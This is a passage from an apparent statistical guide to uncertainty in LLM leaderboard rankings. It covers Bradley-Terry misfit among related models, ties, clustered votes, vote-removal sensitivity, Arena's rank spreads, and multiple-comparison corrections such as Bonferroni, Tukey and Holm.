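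Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs into versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other pairs from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted

log-odds that i beats j = k(sᵢ − sⱼ),

with a separate multiplier k for each kind of relation and k = 1 for unrelated pairs. The Bradley-Terry model requires k = 1 throughout. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, they had 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes.

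| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same lab, different generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

The intervals come from resampling whole families of models. Chance is unlikely to explain the departure from the Bradley-Terry model, since the likelihood-ratio statistic against the model was 177.6 on 3 degrees of freedom. Results for individual pairs had 1.71 times the variance expected from independent votes, but the statistic was still 104 after adjusting for this. A smaller release of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

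In a simpler check without multipliers, Bakshi and colleagues compared each pair's log-odds in direct battles with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. Under the chain rule, the direct log-odds should rise one for one with the implied log-odds, giving a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for pairs of unrelated models and 1.28 for pairs of versions of the same model. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. In Elo points, the direct gap is about 105 and the implied gap about 73.

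If A and B in the five-model example were versions of one model, a multiplier of 1.37 would turn their 25-point gap into an effective gap of 34 points and raise A's chance of winning from 53.6% to 54.9%. Indirect comparisons through other opponents cannot correct this error. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points, while votes spread over other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many were added.

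The violation affected the overall ranking much less. Allowing for the multipliers moved models by 2.2 Elo points on average, and none by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. No two sibling models changed places. The violation therefore matters most when comparing a new version of a model with the old one.

Arena votes compare only two answers at a time, so they can test the chain rule but not the full axiom. To test the full axiom, Bakshi and colleagues had four AI judges choose among two or three answers to each of 200 prompts. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, which shifted the log-odds between that answer and a dissimilar one by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Part of the pooled effect may arise because related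 models do well and badly on the same prompts.

Other departures from the model shrink the gaps. Some AI judges favour whichever answer comes first, and showing each pair in both orders does not fully cancel this bias. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias shrinks the fitted gaps between closely matched models by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good answers. A judge that picks the first one 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its fitted gaps are about 36% of their proper size. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, adding a position term to the model moved GPT-4 into first place ahead of Anthropic's claude-v1, in agreement with human votes.

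Analysts can check for misfit by predicting votes that were left out when fitting the model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) compares the Bradley-Terry model's prediction error on such votes with the error from using each pair's raw win rate. If the raw rates predict better, the fitted ranking may not reflect a true order that holds across all pairs.

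### Ties

Arena voters can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, and the treatment of ties changes what a gap means. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes and found that 30% to 40% of battles were draws.

Some analysts drop ties, as Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) did in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of Compar:IA, a French government arena. The gap then describes the odds of winning among voters who expressed a preference. Others count ties as half-wins, as LMSYS did, and the gap then describes a win rate that ties pull towards 50%. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts ordinary ties as half-wins but excludes "both bad" votes.

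Suppose 140 of the 400 battles between each pair of models in the five-model example were ties, and the other 260 split in the original proportions. The table shows the result for A and B.

| Treatment | Gap in Elo points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 25 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| Half-wins, ordinary formula | 16 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| Half-wins, sandwich formula | 16 | 8.9 | 1.8 |

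Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the gap by about 35%, the share of ties. The ordinary formula then gives too large a standard error because it assumes every vote is a win or a loss, while a tie between well-matched models has a residual near zero. The sandwich standard error uses the actual residuals, so the evidence that A is ahead is as strong as when ties are dropped. This agreement depends on ties being equally common in all pairs. If some pairs tie much more often than others, the two treatments can rank the models differently.

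Software can also make the standard error too small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena's code enters each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. This gives the same scores as counting a tie as half a win for each model, but the dataset has two rows per battle. An ordinary formula that treated the rows as independent would give a standard error of 7.8 points here. Grouping the two rows from each battle before computing the sandwich standard error restores it to 8.9.

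A third approach models the probability of a tie. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, start from two classical formulas. With strengths πᵢ and πⱼ and a tie parameter ν, the Rao-Kupper model sets

P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ),

and gives the remaining probability to ties after allowing for j's wins. It treats a tie as a difference too small for the judge to notice. The Davidson model sets

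P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

and divides the rest between the two models in proportion to their strengths. Under the Davidson model, the decisive votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so dropping ties leaves the target unchanged. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties stretches the gaps. If evenly matched models tie 35% of the time, small gaps come out about 1.35 times as large.

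On Arena data, both formulas misfitted the ties by more than 10% when all pairs shared a single ν. Ameli and colleagues cut this error by a factor of about 100 by giving each pair its own tie parameter, built from contributions by its two models, but they measured the error on the same votes they used for estimation. Bakshi and colleagues tested predictions on held-out votes and found that allowing related models to have a different tie rate reduced prediction error by only about 0.1%.

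Both classical formulas also make ties most likely between models with similar scores. Tang and colleagues found little sign of this in 106,000 Arena battles. Only the 10% of battles with the largest score differences had fewer ties than expected, by at most 11%. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, so they may depend more on the prompt than on the two models. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings raised prediction accuracy by about 1% to 3% in relative terms, even though the test battles included ties. These ratings were updated after every vote, so the experiment does not establish how much ignoring ties would improve a model fitted to the whole voting history.

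The way ties are handled can also affect tests of the model. The multiplier for versions of one model was 1.37 when ties were dropped, 1.19 when they were counted as half-wins, and 1.21 with the Davidson formula.

### Votes by the same person or on the same prompt

The variance formulas above treat battles as independent. A person who likes long answers may favour the same models in every vote, and votes on the same prompt may all reflect its peculiarities. Such votes carry less information than the same number from separate people and prompts. By early 2024, LMSYS had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of about 2.7 per user.

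A cluster-robust variance adds up the terms rₜvₜ within each cluster, such as all the votes of one person, before squaring:

Σ over clusters (Σ in the cluster rₜvₜ)².

Errors in the same direction then reinforce each other, as they do in the real data. If every cluster has m votes and the terms of any two votes in it have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 10 votes per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45. The standard error for A against B in the five-model example rises from 11.0 to 13.2 points, and the interval for the 25-point gap becomes about −1 to 51, which includes zero. For clusters of 2.7 votes, the same correlation would add only 4% to the standard error. Unequal clusters increase the standard error more than equal clusters of the same average size, because a few people who vote hundreds of times strongly influence the squared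 sums.

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole people or whole prompts, with all their votes, instead of single battles. The choice of cluster can change which effects are significant. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each judged the same 20 pairs of stories. Differences between annotators were larger than differences between pairs in 12 of 18 comparisons. Resampling the story pairs left out the differences between annotators and gave more significant effects than a model that included both kinds of difference.

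A leaderboard needs anonymous voter identifiers to make this correction. Zilinskas and colleagues removed one source of dependence by keeping one vote per conversation. But they resampled single battles, which they acknowledge cannot account for users who vote more than once. Liu and colleagues grouped AI judges' votes by prompt, and in simulations their 95% intervals contained the true win probability 94.4% to 95.2% of the time.

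These guarantees improve as the number of clusters grows, regardless of how many votes each cluster contains. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics with 65 participants, warns that the cluster-robust formula can be biased in a sample of that size. It recommends either the cluster jackknife, which refits the model with one person left out at a time, or the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of all of a person's residuals or none of them.

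### Sensitivity to a few votes

Confidence intervals do not show whether removing a few carefully chosen votes would reverse the order of two models. Huang and colleagues developed a fast way to search for such votes. It estimates how much the gap would change without each vote, removes the votes that most support the current order, and refits the Bradley-Terry model. Refitting confirms every reversal the search reports, but the search can miss others.

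Removing two of the 57,477 human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have large residuals and therefore a strong effect on the scores. Other datasets required more removals.

| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the data |
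|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Random removal had far less effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, the leader never changed.

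The standard error shrinks as votes accumulate, but the share of votes that must be removed to reverse a lead depends mainly on the size of the lead. In the five-model example, A has 941 wins and B has 870, so removing 71 of A's wins over B, or 1.8% of the 4,000 votes, makes their scores equal. With 100 times as many votes in the same proportions, A's 25-point lead would be about 23 standard errors from zero, too large to plausibly be due to chance, but removing the right 1.8% of the votes would still erase it.

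A lead that depends on only two votes is a near-tie, much smaller than ordinary sampling error. An interval for the gap would have shown that the data did not settle which of the top two models was better. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that place one model above another only when their separate bootstrap intervals do not overlap. Changing the group in first place on Chatbot Arena then took 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the total.

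Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. Wider gaps between scores may also explain part of the difference, since MT-Bench compares only six models and the same researchers found that sensitivity depends on the size of the gaps.

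## Why overlapping score intervals do not settle an order

Leaderboards usually print a confidence interval for each score but not for the gaps between scores. Readers tend to compare the intervals by eye, treating two models as tied if the intervals overlap and as ordered if they do not. Arena uses the same comparison to compute the range of ranks it prints beside each model. This overlap rule is not equivalent to a test of the gap, because it ignores the covariance between the two scores' errors.

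### Two thresholds for one gap

The 95% intervals for two scores separate when the gap is larger than

1.96 (SEᵢ + SEⱼ),

where SEᵢ and SEⱼ are the standard errors of the scores. The 95% interval for the gap excludes zero when the gap is larger than 1.96 SEᵢⱼ, where SEᵢⱼ is the standard error of the gap itself.

In the five-model example with the average fixed, each score has a standard error of 6.95 Elo points. Each interval extends 13.6 points on either side, so two intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 27.2 points. Every gap has a standard error of 11.0 points, so the interval for a gap excludes zero at 21.5 points. A leads B by 25 points, which is between these two thresholds. A's interval runs from 1036.4 to 1063.6 and B's from 1011.4 to 1038.6, so they overlap by about 2 points, and judging by overlap would count the models as tied. But the interval for the gap runs from about 3 to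 47 points, which puts A ahead.

The overlap rule is stricter because it adds the two standard errors. That sum is the correct standard error for the gap only if the two errors always move in exactly opposite directions. With K models and equal weights for all pairs, the score intervals separate when the gap reaches

1.96 √(2(1 − 1/K))

standard errors of the gap. For two models this is 1.96, and the rule is exact. It is 2.48 for five models and approaches 2.77 on a long list. Two equally strong models chosen in advance would then appear ordered in only 0.6% of repetitions, compared with 5% for a test of the gap.

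If the score intervals of two items do not overlap, the interval for the gap between their scores excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference never exceeds the sum of the two separate standard errors. When the score intervals do overlap, the interval for the gap may still exclude zero, so an overlap check can miss a difference.

The documentation for LMArena's ranking package lists scores from a public set of about 140,000 votes. Grok 4 had an interval from 1,078.4 to 1,108.3, and a preview version of Grok 3 had one from 1,063.7 to 1,078.9, so the two overlap by less than half a point. Their variances are 57.8 and 14.9. If the errors were uncorrelated, the 22-point gap would have a standard error of 8.5 and an interval from about 5 to 39. That interval would include zero only if the correlation between the errors were below −0.92. In an even schedule of ten models with the average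 fixed, the correlation is only −0.11. Grok 4's lead is therefore very likely to be statistically significant, even though the score intervals overlap.

### The effect of the anchor

The standard errors of the scores depend on the anchor, so the choice of anchor changes which intervals overlap. Counting overlaps gives each model a range of ranks. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and the worst rank is the best rank plus the number of other models whose intervals overlap its own.

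With the average score fixed, A's interval starts at 1036.4. B's interval overlaps it, ending at 1038.6, but C's ends below it at 1026.6. A's rank range is therefore 1 to 2.

If the anchor fixes A's score instead, A's standard error is zero and its interval is the single point 1050. The other four scores have standard errors of 11.0 points and intervals of ±21.5. B's interval ends at 1046.5, below A's score, so A ranks first with no apparent uncertainty.

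With E fixed, A's interval also extends 21.5 points on either side and starts at 1028.5. B's interval ends at 1046.5 and C's at 1034.5, so both overlap A's. D's ends at 1006.5, below the start of A's, so A's rank range is now 1 to 3.

| Model | Average fixed | A fixed | E fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 1–3 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 2–3 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 4 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

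All three columns come from the same votes and the same fitted gaps. The intervals do not overlap for 8 of the 10 pairs with the average fixed, 7 with A fixed and 5 with E fixed. A test of each gap separates 9 pairs under any anchor, leaving only B and C unresolved.

Fixing B's score at 1025 produces a contradictory result. A's interval then starts at 1028.5, above B's score, so A is ahead of B. But C's interval reaches 1034.5 and overlaps A's, so A and C are tied, even though C has a lower score than B.

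A poorly measured reference model makes the rule much less sensitive. If the newcomer F were the reference, the intervals for A and B would stop overlapping only at a gap of about 74 points, even though the standard error of their gap is still 11.0.

### False orders among equal models

The overlap rule is too strict for one pair chosen in advance but too lenient for a whole leaderboard. Suppose all five models were equally strong. Under the example's schedule, the gaps between their fitted scores would behave like the gaps between five independent normal draws, each with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The rule would produce at least one false order whenever the highest and lowest draws were more than 27.2 points (3.5 standard deviations) apart, which happens in about 10% of repetitions.

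The problem grows with the number of models. The highest and lowest of 100 independent draws are on average 5.0 standard deviations apart, but two intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.9 standard deviations apart. Among 100 equal models, the rule would therefore produce at least one false ordering about 98% of the time. It would wrongly separate about 29 of the 4,950 pairs on average.

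Each pair still has only a 0.6% chance of a false order, but a reader who scans the list for separated intervals will find the pairs whose scores are furthest apart by chance.

The risk of a false ordering is highest when models are equally strong. Most models on a real leaderboard differ in strength, and sampling error is very unlikely to reverse a difference of several hundred points, so the risk there is greatest within groups of close competitors.

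Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) conclude in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* that inferring ranks from separate score intervals is generally invalid. Depending on the true scores, the resulting rank ranges can be wider than necessary or miss the true rank too often. Their method instead builds rank ranges from intervals for the gaps between scores.

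### The 2024 rule

LMSYS's 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena addressed the problem of many models directly. LMSYS first constructed a region that contains all the true scores together with 95% probability, using the sandwich variance and a chi-squared threshold. For five models, this extends each score's interval from 1.96 to 3.08 standard errors. The approximate rank of model m is then

1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above m's upper limit.

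This one-sided rank counts only the models that are clearly better than m, so it is the best rank compatible with the intervals. If the region contains all the true scores, no model receives a rank worse than its true one. LMSYS noted that swapping the upper and lower limits would give the opposite guarantee, that no model receives a rank better than its true one.

In the five-model example with the average score fixed, the approximate ranks of A to E are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5. The paper instead sets the first model's score to zero and says this loses no generality. That is true for the win probabilities but not for these ranks, which become 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 if A is the first model. The guarantee holds in both cases, so the choice of anchor affects how informative the ranks are but not whether they are valid.

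LMSYS wrote that the multiple-testing correction was "technically required" for ranking but made the intervals more conservative, so it reported intervals both with and without the correction. In its simulations, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, however many models there were. This result supports each interval taken alone, but the guarantee on ranks requires all the intervals to be correct at once, and the result doesn't show how often that happens.

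### Arena's intervals and the one-sided ranks

Arena originally computed its published intervals by bootstrap. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it switched to a closed formula based on the central limit theorem on 23 July 2025, after finding that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals. At the same time, it began to weight battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear in the data. The weights widened the intervals, and Arena warned that the rankings would contain more ties. A change of weighting could therefore turn an order into a tie without any new votes. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary chat sessions, and expected the extra votes to narrow the intervals.

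The published code, which LMArena describes as the code behind all its leaderboards, computes these intervals as marginal intervals. In its example output, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a variance of 10.85 and an interval of ±6.46 points, which is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The calculation does not adjust for the number of models.

It is harder to tell which anchor Arena uses. Arena adds 1,000 points to every score, which does not affect the standard errors. Early leaderboard code set Meta's LLaMA-13B to exactly 800 points in every bootstrap refit, which gave that model an interval of zero width. On one of Arena's text boards from 5 November 2025, with 213 models and 209,178 votes, the narrowest interval was ±8 points, so Arena was not fixing the score of any listed model. The anchor could still be an average or a retired model, since Arena includes battles with retired models in the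 fit but does not list those models.

That board still used one-sided ranks. The ranks that Arena printed match the 2024 formula, applied to the intervals beside the scores. Six models shared first place, and some models ranked above others with higher scores:

| Model | Score and interval | Votes | Place by score | Printed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,464 ± 12 | 3,158 | 3 | 2 |
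| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,451 ± 35 | 282 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,402 ± 12 | 2,435 | 40 | 19 |
| GLM-4.5V | 1,402 ± 42 | 192 | 41 | 5 |

A one-sided rank counts only the models whose lower limits are above a given model's upper limit, so it favors models with few votes, which have wider intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had fewer votes. Its interval reached 1,486, above the leader's lower limit of 1,477, while Gemini's narrower interval stopped at 1,476. GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5V had the same score, but GLM-4.5V ranked 14 places higher because its interval was more than three times as wide.

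### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena replaced this system nine days later. LMArena (2026) dates its post on the ranking method to 14 November 2025. Since then, the board has listed the raw rank and the rank spread. Arena defines the two ends of model M's spread as

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit,

worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit.

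The second count has to leave out M itself. Otherwise every model's worst rank would be one place too low, and A's spread in the example would be 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 2.

The best rank is the same as the old one-sided rank, and the worst rank adds the other bound. On the 5 November board, the new rule would have shown Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ninth place with a spread of 1 to about 45, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in third with a spread of 2 to about 22. In the new format, a shortage of votes shows up as a wide spread.

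If every interval contained its model's true score, every rank spread would contain its model's true rank, because a model whose whole interval lies above M's would truly be better than M, and one whose whole interval lies below M's would truly be worse. The formulas are therefore sound for simultaneous intervals, but Arena applies them to marginal intervals, so the spreads do not have a joint 95% guarantee. Arena's help page overstates what the spread shows by describing it as the range of possible ranks, since a model's true rank can lie outside it.

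The spread can also be too wide. Arena explains the worst rank as the outcome if M's true score were at the bottom of its interval and every other model's were at the top. Because the average is fixed, these errors cannot all occur together. If A's true score were 13.6 points below its estimate, the other four true scores would have to be a total of 13.6 points above their estimates, but the pessimistic scenario raises them by a total of 54.5 points.

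Arena loses further information by treating two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the example, A's spread is 1 to 2 and C's is 2 to 3, so they count as tied. Yet their score intervals do not overlap, and their scores differ by 37 points, or 3.4 standard errors.

### The case for the simple rule

The overlap rule uses only the numbers that a leaderboard already prints, so a reader can check any rank spread without the covariances or a table of every gap. Anyone who wants the covariances can estimate them from public data. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy last updated in April 2026, commits the site to publishing its ranking code and part of its votes.

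The rule is also safe when a reader chooses two models before looking at the results and their intervals do not overlap. Their order then passes a 95% test of the gap under any anchor. Most problems arise when the reader treats overlap as a tie or searches the whole list for pairs whose intervals do not overlap.

A leaderboard could print a second, shorter bar for each model, so that readers could still compare models by eye but the comparison would not depend on the anchor. The bar would extend 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, quasi standard errors on either side of the score. In the example this is 10.8 points, so two bars stop overlapping at a gap of 21.5 points, which is also where the interval for the gap starts to exclude zero. The match is only approximate when quasi-variances do not reproduce every gap's standard error. These bars would need a separate label because they are not 95% intervals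 for the scores.

The shorter bars would also not correct for the number of comparisons. Among 100 equally strong models, they would wrongly separate about 248 pairs on average, compared with 29 for ordinary score intervals.

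## Correcting for many comparisons at once

A correction for multiple comparisons covers a stated family of claims. For a leaderboard of K models, the natural family is all K(K − 1)/2 gaps, or 10 in the example and 90,951 on Arena's board. The analyst must choose the family before seeing the results. Testing only models that finished next to each other does not make the family smaller, because any two models could have ended up adjacent.

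If all five models in the example were equally strong, each uncorrected 95% interval would have a 5% chance of excluding zero. The ten intervals would produce 0.5 false claims on average, and 29% of repetitions would contain at least one. That chance would be 40% if the ten gaps were independent. It is lower because each model appears in four gaps, so an unusually large error in one score tends to cause several false claims at once. With 10 equal models, the chance of at least one false claim is 63%, and 427 equal models would produce about 4,500 false claims on average.

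Two true scores may never be exactly tied. John Tukey held that any two things differ in some decimal place, as Guo and Romano recount in *On Stepwise Control of Directional Errors under Independence and Some Dependence* (2016). But near-ties cause almost the same problem, because an interval that excludes zero by chance is about as likely to show the wrong order as the right one. If the five true scores differed only by tiny amounts, uncorrected intervals would put at least one pair in the wrong order in 14% or more of repetitions.

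### Familywise error and false discovery rate

The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of claims that are false, with the share counted as zero if no claims are made. If an analyst claims an order for 1,000 pairs of models and 40 of the claims (4%) are false, the result is compatible with a false discovery rate of 5%, but it counts as a familywise error. The false discovery rate never exceeds the familywise error rate, and the two are equal when all the models are tied.

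A familywise guarantee should hold whichever models are equal. One shortcut that fails this requirement is to test whether all five scores are equal and use the uncorrected intervals if the test rejects equality. Suppose A, B, C and D are equal and E is far behind. The test almost always rejects equality because of E, and the uncorrected intervals for the six gaps among the other four models then produce at least one false claim 20% of the time.

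Only familywise control limits the probability that at least one model's rank set is wrong. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*. A model's rank set, like Arena's rank spread, comes from counting the models declared better and worse, so all the sets are correct if every declaration is true. A familywise error rate of 5% therefore gives joint coverage of at least 95%. A false discovery rate of 5% does not limit the probability of making at least one false declaration, and a single one can make a set exclude the model's true rank.

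### Bonferroni

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The Bonferroni correction uses this fact by giving each of m comparisons an error rate of 0.05/m, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 0.05. With ten gaps, each two-sided test uses the 0.5% level, which has a critical value of 2.807. A gap must then be 2.807 × 11.0, or 30.8 Elo points, to be significant.

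After the correction, seven of the ten pairs are still resolved. B–C was already unresolved, and C–D (a gap of 28 points) and A–B (25 points) now are too. The interval for A's lead over B widens from 25 ± 21.5 to 25 ± 30.8 points, which includes zero.

The critical value rises slowly with the number of comparisons. It is 4.4 for 100 models and 5.0 for 427. Going from five models to 427 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 9,000 but makes the intervals less than twice as wide. The number of battles needed to offset this widening grows faster, because halving an interval's width takes four times as many battles. To make corrected intervals as narrow as uncorrected ones, a leaderboard would need about twice as many battles with five models and 6.5 times as many with 427. Critical values this large also require the normal approximation to be accurate much farther into its tails than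 a test of one gap at the 5% level does.

### Tukey's studentised range

Bonferroni works for any dependence between the gaps, but its intervals are slightly wider than necessary when the dependence is known. In the balanced example, the errors in the ten gaps behave like the differences between five independent normal variables, each with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The largest of these differences is the range of the five variables, so all ten intervals contain the true gaps whenever the range is below the chosen margin.

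For five standard normal variables, the range stays below 3.858 in 95% of repetitions. Multiplying by 7.8 gives a margin of 30.0 points. A gap's standard error is √2 times the standard deviation of one variable, so the critical value is 3.858/√2 = 2.728 standard errors. This is Tukey's method, which uses the studentised range distribution. "Studentised" means divided by an estimated standard deviation, and the error in that estimate is negligible with this many votes.

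For a balanced design, the joint coverage is exactly 95%. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) note in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* that no other method with equal-width intervals and the same joint coverage gives narrower intervals.

Tukey and Clyde Kramer independently extended the method to unequal errors by using the same critical value with each gap's own standard error. Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, credit Anthony Hayter with proving in 1984 that this extension is conservative, meaning that its error rate is at most the stated 5%. The proof is for independent estimates, but it also covers Bradley-Terry scores if quasi-variances reproduce every gap's standard error exactly, because the gaps then have the same joint distribution as differences between independent estimates.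 No quasi-variances reproduce the standard errors exactly for the newcomer F, which has met only A, so the proof does not apply.

### The chi-squared region

LMSYS's 2024 correction started from a region for all the scores together. With the average fixed, the region contains every set of scores s that satisfies

(ŝ − s)ᵀH(ŝ − s) ≤ 9.488,

where ŝ holds the fitted scores and H is the information matrix. The left side follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples, and 9.488 is its 95% point for K = 5.

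By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no gap within this region can be further from its estimate than √9.488 = 3.080 standard errors, which gives an interval for each gap. An estimated gap must therefore exceed 33.8 points to be significant. The same critical value is valid for every weighted comparison of the scores, such as the average of A and B against the average of C, D and E. A leaderboard that reports only gaps doesn't need this extra coverage, which makes its intervals wider than necessary.

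LMSYS projected the region onto single scores before comparing models. Each score then has a margin of 3.080 × 6.95 = 21.4 points, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than 42.8 points. This threshold is higher than the earlier 33.8 entirely because an overlap check adds the two scores' standard errors. The higher threshold leaves two more pairs, A–C and B–D, unseparated.

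| Correction | Critical value | Gap needed, Elo points | Resolved pairs of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.960 | 21.5 | 9 |
| Tukey | 2.728 | 30.0 | 7 |
| Bonferroni | 2.807 | 30.8 | 7 |
| Chi-squared region, gaps | 3.080 | 33.8 | 7 |
| Chi-squared region, single scores first | 3.080 per score | 42.8 | 5 |

The differences between the methods are small for five models but not for long lists. With 100 models, the critical value is 4.3 for Tukey, 4.4 for Bonferroni and 11.1 for the chi-squared region.

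### The maximum statistic for unbalanced data

Real leaderboards have unequal numbers of battles, so no table contains the right critical value. A simulation can find it from the estimated covariance of the scores:

1. Fit the scores and estimate the covariance matrix of all of them together. The sandwich or cluster-robust version can be used here.
2. Draw a vector of K errors from a normal distribution with mean zero and this covariance.
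3. For each pair of models, divide the absolute difference between their two drawn errors by the standard error of their gap. Record the largest result over all pairs.
4. Repeat the draw many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the critical value.
5. Extend each fitted gap by this number of its own standard errors on either side.

The recorded value is the maximum statistic. All the intervals contain their true score gaps exactly when the largest standardised error in the real data is below the critical value, which happens in about 95% of repetitions. In the balanced example, the simulation reproduces Tukey's critical value of 2.728. With 10,000 draws, the simulated critical value has an error of about 0.02.

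Avelar Menendez and colleagues apply this algorithm to Bradley-Terry scores that vary with the prompt, using the bootstrap to estimate the covariance. They prove that the joint coverage is at least 95% in the limit as the number of battles among a fixed set of models grows.

The simulation gives narrower intervals than Bonferroni because it accounts for the correlation between gaps. In the balanced example, the gaps A–B and A–C have a correlation of 0.5 because they share A's error. The correlation is stronger when the shared model is poorly measured. In the newcomer example, the gaps F–B and F–C have a correlation of 0.86 because most of the error in both comes from F's 400 battles against A.

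If a newcomer has even fewer battles, so that its error dominates its gaps with all five established models, those gaps rise and fall together and act almost like one comparison. The Bonferroni correction is still based on 15 separate gaps and gives a critical value of 2.94. The maximum statistic gives about 2.77, barely above the 2.73 for the five established models alone.

Resampling the data is an alternative to drawing normal errors, but it works badly when counts are small. Bazylik and colleagues ranked political parties by their share of survey answers. If two parties had very few supporters, some resamples contained none for either, and the standardised gap became undefined or infinite. In their simulations, this bootstrap sometimes had joint coverage below the stated level and sometimes gave very wide rank sets. They recommend exact binomial tests for such data.

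A correction also cannot help when the Bradley-Terry model estimates a different order from the one of interest. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks decision-making policies by their mean performance, constructed a case where the Bradley-Terry order differs from the order of the means. A bootstrapped Bradley-Terry procedure with 1,000 comparisons failed to control the familywise error rate at the nominal 5% level in five of six simulation runs.

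### Step-down procedures

The methods so far apply one critical value to every gap. A step-down procedure tests the gap with the strongest evidence first and lowers the critical value after each rejection, because fewer hypotheses remain that could be falsely rejected.

Sture Holm's 1979 procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, rejecting hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Only false hypotheses can come before the first true one it rejects, so if m₀ of the hypotheses are true, the threshold for that first true one is at most 0.05/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value of at most 0.05/m₀. By the Bonferroni argument, the probability of this is at most 5%.

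The example has ten hypotheses, one for each pair of models, that the two models have equal scores. Holm's procedure rejects nine of them, two more than Bonferroni. The p-value for C–D is 0.011, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005. Holm's procedure tests C–D after rejecting seven other hypotheses, so its threshold is 0.05/3 = 0.017, and it rejects C–D as well. It then rejects A–B, which has a p-value of 0.023 against a threshold of 0.025.

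The step-down method of Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf, published in 2005, applies the same idea to the maximum statistic. After each round of rejections, it recomputes the critical value from the remaining gaps, still taking advantage of their correlation. In the example, the first round uses a critical value of 2.728 and rejects seven equalities. With only A–B, B–C and C–D left, the critical value falls to about 2.37, which C–D exceeds at 2.55 standard errors. It then falls to 2.21, which A–B exceeds at 2.28. The total is again nine rejections.

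### Directional errors

An analyst who rejects the hypothesis that A and B are equal, then ranks them by their fitted scores, can still get the order wrong. This is called a directional error, or type III error. If A has the higher fitted score but B is slightly better, the analyst correctly rejects equality but wrongly ranks A first. The usual familywise error rate does not count this mistake.

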